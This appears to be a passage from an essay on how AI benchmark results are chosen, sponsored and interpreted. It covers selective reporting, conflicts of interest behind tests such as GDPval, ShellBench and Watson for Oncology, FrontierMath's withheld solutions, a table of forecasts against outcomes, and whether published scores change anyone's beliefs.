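But companies still choose which results to emphasise. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model has an even chance of winning each of ten tests. There is an 89% chance that both companies can truthfully advertise a lead on at least three tests. A customer who read only one of the advertisements would think the model in it was ahead.

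A developer could avoid this by listing, before it trains a model, which outside tests it will report regardless of the results. Readers would then know that it hadn't picked the tests after seeing the scores.

### Who makes the tests and what they sell

Organizations that publish tests often benefit from the results. Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, sells data for training AI models, as does Snorkel AI. A low score on a difficult test can help such companies persuade developers to buy more data. OpenAI built GDPval and sells the models that the test measures. SemiAnalysis, which made GDPx, sells research to businesses that want to know how AI will develop. Safety groups don't sell models, but alarming results can bring them attention and donations.

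A sponsor's interests don't always predict a test's results. The Center for AI Safety's first result on the Remote Labor Index was so low that people used it to argue for calm, although a cynic might have expected a safety group to exaggerate what AI can do. A sponsor's motives are a reason to examine a test closely, but they don't show whether its results are wrong, or in which direction.

DARPA benefited from its desert race even though every vehicle failed, because teams and their sponsors paid for most of the research and the failure gave them a reason to come back. Ten years later, DARPA credited the race with creating a community of engineers and inventors, but admitted that its effects on the technology were hard to quantify. A test can succeed for the organisers even if the public learns very little from it.

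ShellBench comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, which is also responsible for one of the five harnesses tested. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenClaw and the three other open-source harnesses were slightly more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Code. The result may be correct, and the foundation designed the test with several partners, including the University of California, Berkeley. But the foundation chose the tasks on which its own harness did well. An independent group could check the result by choosing new tasks of the same kind and running all five harnesses on them.

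The research on Watson for Oncology had a clearer conflict of interest. Every study but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff among its authors. IBM had not submitted the product to critical review by outside scientists, and no independent study had examined whether it worked. A South Korean investor told STAT that a clinical trial would be too risky for IBM because a poor result would be very bad news. IBM also had little to gain from a trial, since hospitals had already bought the product.

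OpenAI has had access to the FrontierMath problems, so Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, withheld the solutions to some of them from the company. This is at least a partial remedy, because testers can compare a model's results on the two sets. If the model does much better on the problems whose solutions its maker has seen, they have reason to suspect that this access helped.

Withholding solutions works best against large distortions. Suppose testers withhold the solutions to 50 problems and a model solves a quarter of those problems. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the testers could easily miss an unfair advantage of five points. Withholding more solutions would make the check more sensitive, but very hard mathematics problems are expensive to write.

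### Forecasts against outcomes

If public tests make the debate less exaggerated, people should gradually get better at predicting the results. Two groups of forecasters have compared their expectations with events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent benchmark results. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically, described events as moving faster than its team later found them to be.

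Both can be right, because the experts expected much less than the scenario did. Other forecasts have also missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome | Estimate of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle will win the 2004 desert race (Negron) | The best stopped after about 7.4 miles | Too high |
| Somebody will finish in autumn 2005 (Whittaker) | Five vehicles finished | About right |
| People will build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029 (Willison) | Agents built a rough one within days | Perhaps too low |
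| The longest time horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | By March, Cotra thought this much too low | Too low |
| Agents doing AI research will get stuck on errors (nine of 11 collaborators) | They fixed the errors and completed their papers | Too low |
| 27% of beginners with AI and 12% without it will complete core laboratory tasks (experts and forecasters) | 5.2% and 6.6% did | Too high |

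The table's recent forecasts about what AI systems could do at a computer were too low, and the only recent forecast that was too high was about what people could do with AI's help. Watson fits this pattern because it did well at the quiz but then disappointed people who expected it to change medicine. But these are a few well-known examples, and a representative sample of forecasts might show a different pattern.

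If the pattern holds, someone who underestimated the next test score could still overestimate what the technology will do for hospitals or small charities. Correcting the first mistake could even make the second worse. For example, a treasurer who learns that agents do better on bookkeeping tests than she thought may let her bookkeeper go before finding out whether the agent can handle her charity's missing receipts.

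### Do results change anyone's mind?

Benchmark results have changed some specialists' beliefs. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that many of his colleagues looked down on deep learning until striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark they broadly understood, started to change their minds. This is one researcher's recollection, but it suggests that benchmark results can change people's minds if, like those colleagues, they know what the test involves and what earlier programs scored. Most people who hear that a model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 don't know either of these things.

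A local test can also change a decision. After the Danish study found that Watson agreed with the hospital's doctors only about a third of the time, the hospital decided not to buy the system. The test was a crude measure of quality, but it used the hospital's own standards and informed a specific purchase. National legislatures rarely have such a specific question to decide.

Kapoor and colleagues report that policy analysts, industry leaders and organizations that study AI risks have all used METR's chart to argue that AI is improving rapidly. This shows that test results reach influential people, but not that the results changed their views. Those who cited the chart may have already expected rapid progress, and skeptics may have left it out of their arguments.

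People who use AI themselves may learn more about it than people who only read about it. In the biology trial, participants with access to AI became less confident that it helped, while those without access became more confident. Both groups did the same laboratory work, so the trial doesn't show how newspaper readers respond to a score. But it suggests that impressions of AI can become more exaggerated when people can't check them.

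None of these cases involved measuring how published scores affect what the public or legislators believe. A fairly cheap experiment could measure this by randomly showing some people the headline about 97% failure, showing others the same result with its date and the later 15.8%, and showing a third group nothing. Everyone would then predict the best score a year later and estimate how many freelance illustrators will be earning a living from their work by then.

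The researchers should check the answers after a year, because asking people only whether they felt more or less worried would not show who had become better informed. If the people who saw both scores made better predictions about the index but not about the illustrators, they would have learned about the test from the scores but not much about work. Repeating the experiment with legislative staff would show whether people who follow AI for a living do any better.
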